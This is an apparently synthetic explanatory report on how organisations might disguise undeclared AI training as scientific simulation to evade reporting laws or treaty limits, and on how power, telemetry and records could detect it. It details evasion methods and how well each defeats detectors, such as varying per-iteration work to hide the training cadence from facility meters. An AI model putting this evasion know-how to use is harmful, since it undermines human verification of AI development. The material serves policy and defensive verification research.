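# Disguising Undeclared AI Training as Scientific Simulation, and How It Could Be Detected

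## AI training, scientific simulation and what a verifier can observe

Developers train large AI models on the same kind of chip that scientists now use to simulate the climate or a chemical reaction. These chips are called accelerators, and most are graphics processors (GPUs). Laws in California and the European Union impose duties on models whose training exceeds a certain size, and proposed international agreements would cap or pause large training runs. None of these rules restricts simulation. An organisation that wanted to train a large model without reporting it could therefore claim that its chips were running simulations.

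The verifier is the party that checks such a statement. The declared workload is the work that the hardware's owner or user reports. If that report is false, the simulation it names is the cover workload. How hard the false report is to detect depends on how much training and simulation differ when observed from outside the program, and on what the verifier can measure.

### The training step and the simulation step

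A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them in a loop. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide each iteration into three phases. In the forward pass, the network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the program measures their error. In the backward pass, the program calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change that error. This phase takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). The optimizer update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In its simplest form, the new weights are w − ηg, where w is the old weights, g is the gradient and η is a small step size. Inference, the use of a finished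 model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass.

In a large training run, groups of chips must also synchronise. Each group computes gradients from its own share of the batch, then waits for the slowest group to finish so that they can average their gradients over the network and apply the same update to every copy of the weights. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle that repeats about once a second. Heavy computing fills 55–80% of each cycle, and power draw then falls by roughly 30% while the chips communicate. This regular rhythm is the run's cadence.

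A simulation also runs as a loop. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores wind, temperature, pressure and humidity for each one. Each chip holds a patch of neighbouring cells. In each step, it applies the equations of motion to calculate the patch's state a short time later, perhaps a few simulated minutes. Cells at the edge of a patch depend on cells on other chips, so chips with adjacent patches exchange boundary values before the next step. A molecular simulation similarly computes the forces on atoms, moves each atom slightly, and exchanges data between chips about atoms near the borders of their regions.

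A simulation spread over many chips also alternates between computing and waiting, so its power readings may look similar to those of training. But a simulation has no backward pass and no weights to update. Its chips mostly exchange data with a few neighbours, with an occasional sum over the whole machine, whereas ordinary training averages gradients across all copies of the model at every step. Some simulations resemble training more than others. Some chemistry codes, for example, spend much of their time multiplying large matrices, which is also the main operation in training.

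Kimpson and colleagues' detector for a facility meter responds to any persistent periodic schedule, and they name a non-AI program with a training-like cycle among the things that could set it off. They tested it on synthetic power traces in which the permitted workload was inference, so it is still unknown how often a real climate model would trigger it.

AI training and scientific simulation share hardware because both apply the same arithmetic to very many numbers at once and need fast memory and fast links between chips. Rahman and Tajdari ran both on one set of Nvidia cards, with 867 runs of training and 65 of scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies. The two typically differ in numerical precision. Climate and physics codes often use 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers or shorter ones. An Nvidia H100 does less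 than a tenth as many operations per second at 64 bits as at 16.

### Rules that turn on the difference

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The statute, as archived by AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts such a run. The developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model and must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

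The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page still lists the threshold as 10^26, but this may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to change the definition. The statute requires it to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

The European threshold is ten times lower. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The 2026 amendments did not change that figure, though the Commission can do so by delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning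 that it will. A hidden run would breach that duty. These rules have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US federal government. The requirement ended when the order was rescinded in January 2025.

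All of these thresholds count only operations used to train a model. A laboratory that uses 10^26 operations to simulate the ocean has no duty to notify under any of them. The duty therefore depends on whether the work is classed as training. Neither SB 53 nor Article 52 provides for sensors in data centres. Both rely mainly on developers to report, although the Commission may also designate a model it learns of by other means.

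The case for measuring comes from more demanding proposals. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2025 draft international agreement under which states would monitor training above set thresholds and restrict or prohibit it, but allow inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that some states would see an advantage in cheating on such an agreement, so its parties need a way to confirm that known data centres are not being used for large training runs. They add that developers can spread one run over many sites. A centre with 5,000 chips might therefore need monitoring, and many scientific machines are at least that large.

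*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for means to slow AI if that became necessary. Those means are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey of the field, concludes that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification would let them restart. This matters to scientific computing centres because a verifier who cannot tell a climate model from a training run has to stop both or let both run.

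### Tenant and operator

This literature describes two kinds of evader. The first, a tenant, runs jobs on hardware that someone else operates, such as a rented cloud machine or a university's supercomputer. In Rahman and Tajdari's account, the tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the layer that divides the machine among users, or the hardware. The company or centre that runs the machine can therefore do the verifying, or at least keep honest records for a verifier. A tenant can respond by splitting one training run across several providers so that each hosts only a small part. This works if the individual hosts cannot recognise training on their own chips.

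An operator is harder to check, because it owns or runs the hardware and controls all the software on it. It decides which jobs run and when, and what else shares the building. Kimpson and colleagues assume that it also controls the power supply between the chips and the verifier's meter, including any batteries that could smooth the load, but cannot tamper with the meter itself. Every experiment of this kind makes a similar assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp assume a probe that belongs to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari assume chips built so that the operator can neither switch off the readings nor replace them with fake ones, which software alone cannot guarantee.

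### The evidence channels

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chip to national intelligence work. A verifier can use the following channels to tell training from simulation.

- On-chip telemetry consists of readings that a chip reports about itself. Rahman and Tajdari use nine of them, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, once a second; collection costs almost nothing and exposes no code or data, but an operator's software could forge the readings or replay old ones.
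- A current probe clamps around the power cables of a single card. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled theirs ten million times a second, fast enough to pick out the optimizer update, but the verifier needs physical access and probably a continuing presence on site.
- A facility power meter on an input cable covers many chips at once. It needs only about two readings a second to follow a cadence in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, and it adds together every job behind it.
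- Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips, which a verifier could compare with the traffic that the declared workload ought to produce. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis among the problems still to solve.
- Records include job logs, saved intermediate results and attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software that it loaded. A verifier can also rerun part of a declared job on trusted hardware and see whether the recorded result appears.
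- People who work at the site may report a violation or contradict one another in interviews. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively ready for use, with an effect that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

A verifier can use a physical measurement to identify the class of work it resembles, as Gargiulo and Kulp do, or to check whether it fits the specific job the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes the second approach. The verifier compares the new trace with reference recordings made earlier on the same hardware under permitted workloads. This limits what a dishonest operator can hide, provided that the reference is sound, and the study also tests an operator who secretly trains while the verifier is recording it. The study uses only AI workloads, so the method is promising for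 simulation but still needs to be tested there.

### Counting operations

The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a second that a chip can perform, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the program achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 29 days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 in about 289 days. This takes roughly 7 million and 70 million chip-hours respectively, the unit in which computing centres keep their accounts.

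A verifier can count chips and hours fairly well, but it has to estimate utilisation. If its estimate is too low, it will underestimate how much training an evader could have done. At 60% utilisation, the same machine passes 10^25 operations in 19 days. The number of operations a centre declares for a 64-bit simulation also greatly understates how much 16-bit training would fit into the same hours. The cautious approach is to assume that any unexplained chip-hour went to training at the best utilisation a skilled team could reach. Scher and Thiergart's "compute accounting" applies the same logic to a whole data centre, which has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

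### Counting errors

Suppose a computing centre runs 1,000 jobs in a month, of which 990 are real simulations and 10 are hidden training. A detector flags 9 of the 10 training jobs, a detection rate of 90%. It also flags 20 of the 990 simulations, so its false-alarm rate, the share of permitted work it flags as training, is about 2%. Even with this low rate, 20 of the 29 flagged jobs the verifier has to investigate are real simulations. The rarer hidden training is, the larger the share of flagged jobs that are false alarms.

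A detection rate also depends on which disguises were in the examples used to build the detector. In a held-out test, researchers leave one type of disguise out of those examples and then measure how much of that type the detector catches. If it catches 99 of 100 recordings of familiar disguises but only 60 of 100 of the unfamiliar one, 60% is the better guide to how it would perform against an evader who invents something new. Gargiulo and Kulp ran such tests on four strategies, all meant to make training look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran them on twenty families of disguises, a few of which imitated scientific computing or mixed training with other non-AI work.

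A false-alarm rate has to be stated for a particular period and population of workloads. Kimpson and colleagues set theirs at 1% for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so a verifier who acted on every alarm would accuse a compliant facility about three times a day. To avoid this, the paper combines a day's windows into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Rahman and Tajdari report a 3% rate for all work other than training, including inference. Only 65 of their 537 permitted runs were scientific computing, and a climate centre would want the rate for those alone.

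## What counts as disguising training as science

An operator or tenant disguises training as science when a rule requires someone to report, limit or refrain from starting a training run, and the operator or tenant declares permitted scientific computing instead of training. This definition leaves out intent because no instrument can measure it, though a regulator would want to establish intent before imposing a penalty.

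Whether the first condition is met depends on the rule. Rahman and Tajdari describe a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and place those above 10^22 under monitoring. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whatever the model is for. The laws now in force are narrower. The European threshold applies to general-purpose models and the Californian one to foundation models. A very large network that only predicts rainfall would probably fall outside both laws but inside the treaty, so calling its training a simulation would count as a disguise only under the treaty.

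### Four forms

The simplest disguise is a false label, where the operator trains a model in the ordinary way but reports the run as a simulation. This doesn't slow the training, but any measurement that separates ordinary training from ordinary simulation will expose it. Researchers who test a detector on undisguised workloads are in effect testing it against false labels.

Mimicry changes how the training runs so that its power draw, memory use or network traffic resembles a simulation's. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this masking, and their examples of workloads to imitate include weather and climate forecasting and physics simulation. Mimicry usually makes training slower or learning less efficient, because the changes are made to disguise the training rather than to improve it.

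In interleaving, the operator also runs a real simulation, either alternating it with the hidden training or running it on some of the chips. The operator can show the simulation's genuine output to anyone who asks, so the verifier has to work out whether the simulation needed all the time claimed for it.

A tenant can also misuse a research allocation by winning computer time for a stated project and using it for training. The false statement is then in the application, which a committee approved months earlier. The tenant may run the training job under its real name, where the centre's staff can see it, if nobody compares the job with the award.

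### Other ways to evade a training rule

Compute structuring takes its name from banking, where structuring means breaking a large transaction into pieces too small to report. Seferis and Fist describe two ways to do this with training. A developer can run the pieces one after another, passing the partly trained weights from one account or provider to the next, or run them in parallel and have them exchange updates. Seferis and Fist also count masking as compute structuring, although masking hides the kind of work, as when a developer claims to be running a climate model. A developer who only splits a run may truthfully label each piece as training and hide only the run's total size.

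To detect training runs split into smaller jobs, Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers check their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. That body would add up a customer's jobs when they follow one another or exchange a lot of data. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. The scheme would fail if the pieces could train with almost no communication. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates internet monitoring and bandwidth caps as likely ineffective, and chip tracking, whistleblowing programmes and limits on unregistered hardware as better measures.

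A secret data centre needs no cover workload, since the verifier does not know that the chips exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that under an agreement the large clusters would be known and monitored, leaving violators with small hidden ones. The draft treaty's commentary roughly estimates that finding a site is easy at 100,000 chips, probably easy at 10,000, of unclear difficulty at 1,000, and possibly quite difficult below 100.

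A forger can train in the ordinary way and report false telemetry. This differs from mimicry, which uses unusual execution but produces accurate readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to a classifier helps against forged telemetry.

An honest simulation that a detector flags by mistake is a false alarm. It fails the first condition, because no covered training took place.

### Training inside a scientific project

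Some scientific work includes training, and some includes nearly everything that training does. Both kinds test the definition.

Molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, is one example. Accurate forces come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so many groups now train a neural network, called an interatomic potential, to reproduce those calculations with a fraction of the computation. The network predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. A backward pass then gives the force on each atom, which is the rate at which the energy falls as that atom moves. *UMA* (2025), which presents a family of these potentials, notes that the finished model needs considerably more computation to run because of this pass. A simulation with a trained potential can therefore run a forward and a backward pass at every step without changing any weights.

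Numerical precision is not conclusive evidence either. The UMA team did most of its training in BF16, a 16-bit format that is common for language models but unusual for interatomic potentials, then restored the lost accuracy with a short period of 32-bit training.

Training a potential still counts as training, and whether it must be declared depends on how much computation it uses. *UniFFBench* (2025), a comparison of such models with laboratory measurements, lists half a billion atomic structures in UMA's training data and about 50 million active parameters in its largest version. Assuming six operations per active parameter for each atom and 100 atoms per structure, one pass through the data takes about 1.5 × 10^19 operations. This estimate is crude because the network also processes pairs of neighbouring atoms and training may repeat the data. Even if the true figure were a thousand times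 higher, it would be less than a five-hundredth of the European threshold, though it would exceed the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. A chemist who trained such a model and declared only "molecular dynamics" would breach the treaty but neither of the laws.

Suppose a group with a materials science award fine-tunes a general language model on research papers. This is still training rather than simulation, whatever the papers are about, and the model keeps its general abilities. If the group's application described the fine-tuning, the training is declared and not disguised. If the application described simulations of alloys, the group has misused its allocation, and the run counts as disguised training in the sense used here if it is large enough for a rule to cover it. The draft treaty would ban fine-tuning above 10^23 operations. Chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second and run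 at 40% of that would reach this limit in about 70,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 chips.

An application that promises only "AI for materials discovery" is harder to judge, because that description fits both a small interatomic potential and a large language model. The verifier would have to ask which model the group started from and how many operations it plans to use. The draft treaty also allows its technical body to authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. If that body did the same for science, an evader could admit to training and lie only about the model.

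### A backward pass without a neural network

Weather forecasting provides the clearest case of a program that looks like training but is not. A forecast needs a starting state with values for every cell of the model, but instruments measure only some of these values, at scattered places and times. Four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, searches for the starting state that best fits the previous forecast and all the observations made over several hours.

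1. The program takes the previous forecast as its first guess, x_b, for the state at the start of the window.
2. It runs the weather model forward through the window and calculates what each instrument should have recorded.
3. It compares these values with the real observations and combines all the mismatches into one number, the cost.
4. It runs an adjoint model backward from the end of the window to the start. This gives the gradient of the cost, here taken over the numbers in the starting state instead of over weights.
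5. It adjusts the starting state to lower the cost, and returns to step 2.
6. After some tens of rounds it stops, and the forecast begins from the improved state.

The cost has two parts:

J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − x_b) + ½ Σᵢ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (Hᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here x₀ is the starting state and xᵢ is the state the model reaches from it at time i. The observations at that time are yᵢ, and Hᵢ converts a model state into the values the instruments would show. B and Rᵢ describe the expected errors in the previous forecast and in the observations, so that more reliable information counts for more. The first term penalises departures from the previous forecast, and the second penalises disagreement with the observations.

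Steps 2, 4 and 5 correspond to the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. The adjoint model and the backward pass of a neural network also both apply the chain rule of calculus from the last operation back to the first. But 4D-Var adjusts a description of the atmosphere on one morning, while training adjusts weights that will later turn new inputs into new outputs.

Seismic inversion resembles training even more closely, though it uses no neural network and produces a map of the ground. Geophysicists set off vibrations, called shots, at many points and record the echoes. The program starts with an estimate of how fast waves travel through each block of rock, simulates every shot, propagates the differences between simulated and recorded echoes backward, and corrects the estimate. Because the shots are independent, a cluster can simulate them on separate groups of chips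 and then sum the gradients over the whole machine, much as training averages gradients across copies of a model.

So a verifier cannot define AI training as a program with a backward pass, or even as one that sums gradients across a cluster. The draft treaty avoids the problem by tying "parameters" to the flow of information through a neural network, which excludes both 4D-Var and seismic inversion. If a forecasting centre put a neural network inside its weather model and let the same loop adjust the weights, that part would be training. A lawyer can apply this distinction by reading the code, but it can't be drawn from power readings. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate may not apply to a forecasting centre, because the scientific programs they name normally involve no adjoint pass.

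### Is science good cover?

The argument that it is rests on four premises:

- Simulation gets lighter scrutiny than AI work.
- Measurements do not reliably separate it from training.
- The cover story survives other checks, such as a look at the customer's business.
- Cover costs less than the alternatives.

Lighter scrutiny would have to come from the rules or from how inspectors apply them. The draft treaty allows for it, since verification would vary with how likely a cluster is to do AI work, and a centre that has forecast weather for decades would presumably rank low. But the treaty would also cover every supercomputer, require continuous on-site verification of all covered clusters, and have chips switched off wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance. Scher and Thiergart would exempt a data centre only for having too few chips or the wrong type, which an inspector can confirm,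 and not for what its owner claims to run. No such regime exists yet. A finished inspection protocol would do much to settle whether scientific sites would get lighter scrutiny, especially if it set the inspection hours per chip for scientific and commercial sites.

Those who doubt that scientific cover would work have a good initial case on measurement. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from inference and from 25 non-AI workloads with 97% accuracy when no one was disguising the workloads. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) also expected observable properties to distinguish scientific computing from AI. Seferis and Fist go further, arguing that masking can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. They therefore set a threshold for each of the three and class any job that exceeds them all as training,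 whatever it looks like.

This argument is weaker against scientific cover than it appears, because large simulations also exceed the thresholds. Seferis and Fist suggest a first threshold of 10^24 operations, estimated from the hardware's theoretical capacity. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would pass it in 12 days whether it was training a model or simulating the ocean, so the method flags honest runs along with hidden ones. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because they expect few customers at that scale, but a national computing centre may have dozens. The claim that masking can only add to a workload's resource use is also too strong for bandwidth. Seferis and Fist cite small experiments in which training that synchronised less often needed about 500 times less communication. A test on production science codes, including 4D-Var and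 interatomic potentials, would settle the matter if it reported the false alarms on honest runs and the detection rate for training made to resemble them.

The cover story must then convince human reviewers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check on whether a customer's declared use fits its actual business, intended for screening buyers before a sale. A chatbot company that books six months of ocean modelling would fail this check. Scientific projects also have named investigators, colleagues who expect results, and output that another group can examine, so a tenant who invents a project has to invent all of these too. The check works much less well on a university or national laboratory that runs both climate models and AI, because it would only have to misreport how it divided the computing hours between them. A blind trial could give reviewers a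 mixture of real and invented projects and measure how many of the invented ones they catch.

Whether a disguise is worth its cost depends on what the evader would otherwise have to do. The Californian and European laws mostly require reporting and publishing documents, and an elaborate disguise could easily cost more than that. The comparison changes under a ban, because complying means not training the model at all.

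A false label requires no extra computing, while interleaving training with a real simulation uses chip time to run the simulation. The available measurements for mimicry come from training that was made to look like inference or compared with it. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28–69%. In tests on a small language model, Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguise most effective against their power-meter detector did not slow training but required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows yet whether imitating a simulation would slow training less or require less extra computing.

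The other ways to hide training also have drawbacks. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but one of those would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Training faster would require linking many of them, which the treaty also prohibits. Baker and colleagues warn that a small fraction of the world's AI computing could fall within the verification's margin of error, so a developer that needs little computing may not need a cover story at all. To settle the question, researchers would have to estimate the cost of each route for the same amount of training and the same chance of getting caught.

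### Science compared with inference

Most research on disguised training assumes that the evader will claim to be running inference. This makes sense in a commercial data centre, where inference is common and uses the same models, chips and low-precision arithmetic as training. An AI company doesn't need to explain why it is running inference, but it would attract attention at once if it declared thousands of chips' worth of climate simulation.

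Large training runs behave less like inference than like scientific simulation. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to use tens of thousands of accelerators fairly constantly, with regular communication between machines and little traffic to the outside world. A service that answers users' requests has fluctuating demand and constant outside traffic, which is why Seferis and Fist mention fake internet traffic as a way of posing as one. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, inference also lacks a steady cadence because the mix of requests changes at every step, so a hidden training run stands out against it. A large simulation, by contrast, runs for days or weeks on many synchronised chips, has its own rhythm, and may send nothing outside until it finishes.

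Energy use is also harder to check for a simulation than for inference. Rahman and Tajdari reason that training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text. If the verifier knows how much text a service processed, it can look for energy that the declared work does not explain. A simulation processes no text, so the verifier would need to know how much energy that particular code uses for a given amount of work, such as one simulated year.

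Differences in numerical precision help the verifier. A 64-bit climate code uses different parts of the chip from 16-bit training, and the draft treaty would allow limits on precision for this reason. Such a limit would do little harm to a centre that runs only 64-bit codes, but it would seriously harm one whose chemists also train interatomic potentials.

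## Training made to look like a simulation

### What a sensor can infer about a program

A sensor can measure how much current a chip draws, how full its memory is or how much data crosses its connections, but it cannot directly measure what the computation is for. To decide whether the chip is training a model or simulating an ocean, a verifier has to compare these readings with readings from known programs.

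Scientific programs can be easy to recognise from the current they draw. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, attached one power sensor to a rack of 36 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran benchmark programs, which imitate the calculations in common scientific codes, 50 times each. They then trained a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to identify the program from about eight seconds of current. Ten programs ran long enough to test, and the classifier recognised three of them without error, including a plasma code. But it recognised only 3% of the samples from one linear-equation solver, because that program's current was almost flat and resembled that of another program with a flat current.

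A classifier of this kind can identify only programs that were in its training examples. Copos and Peisert also gave each program the same input every time, used ordinary processors rather than GPUs, and left out users who try to avoid detection. Their result is encouraging for a computing centre that wants to confirm that an honest user is running the code they named, but it does not include a detection rate for users who disguise AI training as that code.

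The best-known data on AI workloads have the opposite gap, because every labelled job ran a neural network. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released sensor readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a GPU cluster and invited others to work out what each job was running. Their best classifier, also a random forest, was right 93% of the time from one minute of readings, but it only had to choose among 26 types of neural network. Tang and colleagues planned to add scientific applications later.

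The challenge therefore tested how well a classifier can tell one AI model from another, but later papers have cited it for broader claims. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as an earlier demonstration that a classifier can distinguish machine learning from other computing, but all of its labelled jobs are machine learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites 95% accuracy in identifying AI training for classifiers built on similar datasets. According to the same paper, power readings alone cannot distinguish training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, so a verifier would also need other signals.

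Two studies from 2026 help examine that claim, one using only a power meter and the other using nine signals from the chip.

### Finding a training run in a building's power

A facility meter adds up the power of thousands of chips, which makes the cadence of training easier to see because the chips work in step. When N chips all pause at the same moment to exchange gradients, the total fluctuation grows in proportion to N. If the chips fluctuated independently, their highs and lows would mostly cancel, and the total fluctuation would grow only with the square root of N. For 10,000 chips, that is a factor of 10,000 instead of 100. Kimpson and colleagues could barely see the cadence on a single A100 card, which has no other cards to wait for, because it changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

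Power companies can detect such swings from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how engineers model data centres' power use, reports that a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion showed a cycle that repeated about every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem.

Facility-scale measurements are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data. Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of disturbances to the electricity grid, and is based on published measurements. In the simulated data centre, one main job accounts for 90% of peak computing power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In half of the recordings, the main job is a large training run. In the other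 half, it is inference that the operator has declared. Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference model themselves and did not check it against measured power.

The detector has to follow a cadence that moves. Each training step takes as long as its slowest chip, so an overheating card or a congested link can change the rhythm for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method for following a drifting tone from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It has five steps:

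1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. For each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. Divide each of these values by the frame's median. The result is a contrast, which does not change if power rises at every frequency at once.
4. Choose one frequency per frame so that the path through all the frames has the highest total contrast. Every move to a neighbouring frequency incurs a penalty, so the path can follow a slow drift but gains little by hopping between random peaks.
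5. Average the score over the frames and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of recordings without the large training run exceeded it.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/N) max [ Σⱼ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σⱼ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, and L is the logarithm of the contrast. The penalty λ is 1 for each step between neighbouring frequencies, and the maximum is over all possible paths.

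When the operator did not try to hide the training, this method detected at least 96% of runs, even when their cadence drifted widely. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of runs that drifted moderately. The method needs a meter that averages its readings over no more than about half a second. With one-second averaging, which smooths out a cycle that repeats once a second, detection fell to 32%.

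Real training can also be slower than the simulated runs. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a study of grid risk, gives iteration lengths of one to ten seconds and cites measured power swings as slow as one every few tens of seconds. If iterations take longer than about 3.3 seconds, the run's main frequency is below the range the detector searched. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but they did not measure detection at those frequencies.

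An operator who knows how the detector works can try to hide the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings, and the detector still caught at least 95% of recordings at 43 of them. Inserting idle time between iterations hid at most 24% of five-minute recordings and made training take 159% longer. Varying the amount of work in each iteration was more effective. One form hid 55% of recordings and another hid 73%, and neither slowed the chips down. Both require the extra computing mentioned earlier, which was 267% for the first form and 93% for the second, or 81% once the researchers had tuned the training settings.

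A verifier can catch more of these runs by watching for longer. One test combined successive recordings over a day of simulated readings. Within six hours it had caught every run that used the first form, and by the end of the day it had caught 87% of those that used the second. Almost all of the rest would have escaped that test however long it ran. An energy store between the chips and the meter could smooth out the power draw that the meter records without slowing training. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate one, but they suggest the verifier could respond by putting a meter between the store and the chips.

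All of these figures are for training hidden behind declared inference, and they probably do not apply to training disguised as scientific simulation. An operator who declares inference has to remove the cadence of training, while one who declares a large simulation would have to make that cadence match the simulation's own. This might take much less than 93% more computing, or it might be impossible for some codes, but no one has measured it.

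### Loads that share a power trace

Kimpson and colleagues also ran a control test on loads that resemble training but train nothing. They simulated five:

- a program that goes through every phase of a training step and then discards the update
- a program that calculates gradients but never changes any weights
- a loop of non-AI calculations with a cycle like that of training
- a power controller that switches regularly between high and low
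- an inference service that receives its requests at regular intervals

For this test they gave the verifier eight features of each trace, rather than only the single score described above. They tried three ways of classifying the traces, all of which separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. With the false-alarm rate on inference set at 1%, all three methods classified each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of traces. But on a real training run whose chips did not stay synchronized, one method detected only 59% of traces and another only 47%.

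The non-AI program on this list has a synthetic power trace. Kimpson and colleagues made it by taking their model of training and softening the transitions between high and low power, so it was almost certain to set off the detector. The test shows that an honest simulation with a training-like cycle would cause false alarms nearly all the time, which would be a problem for scientific computing centres if real simulations have such a cycle. The test doesn't establish whether any do, and the answer may well vary between codes. The chips running a climate model, for example, might wait for their neighbours so briefly, or so often, that a facility meter records hardly any dip.

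The program that only calculates gradients is closer to real scientific computing, because 4D-Var and molecular simulations with a trained potential also run backward passes without changing any weights. If their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm as training, a power detector would flag them too.

Kimpson and colleagues explain the result with an argument that covers every possible detector. Whatever its design, a detector that works from a power trace is a rule that gives each trace x some probability φ(x) of an alarm. If workload A produces trace x with probability p_A(x), the share of its traces that the detector flags is

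flag rate of A = Σₓ φ(x) p_A(x)

Suppose workload B produces the same traces with the same probabilities. Its flag rate is then the same sum for any φ, so a better classifier cannot separate the two workloads.

Kimpson and colleagues reject two apparent ways around this. The first is to use the amount of power as well as its rhythm. But the meter records only total power, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy each one uses. A program with many low-energy operations can therefore draw as much power as one with fewer high-energy operations. The second is to sample faster, which allowed Gargiulo and Kulp to pick out the optimizer update with their current probe. Faster sampling does not help against the program that discards its updates, because that program really does calculate them.

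The argument extends to traces that are similar without being identical. Statisticians measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance, d, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have nothing in common. For any detector,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d

For example, suppose training disguised as an ocean model produces traces at a distance of 0.2 from those of the real model. If the verifier accepts false alarms on 1% of honest recordings, no detector can catch more than 21% of recordings of disguised training. Longer recordings usually increase the distance because small differences accumulate, but not if the traces are identical.

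A second kind of measurement would make evasion harder because the evader would have to match both at once, and two programs that draw the same power may still use memory or the network very differently. A verifier can also use the power trace to limit how much computing could be hidden, without identifying the type of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, calculates this upper limit for a given trace.

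### Nine signals from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari took more kinds of measurement, but much less often. Their nine telemetry signals, each read once a second, include two clock speeds and the traffic into and out of the card, as well as power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. From each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, they calculated 166 statistics, including averages, spreads, how strongly a signal repeats, and how quickly memory use reaches a plateau.

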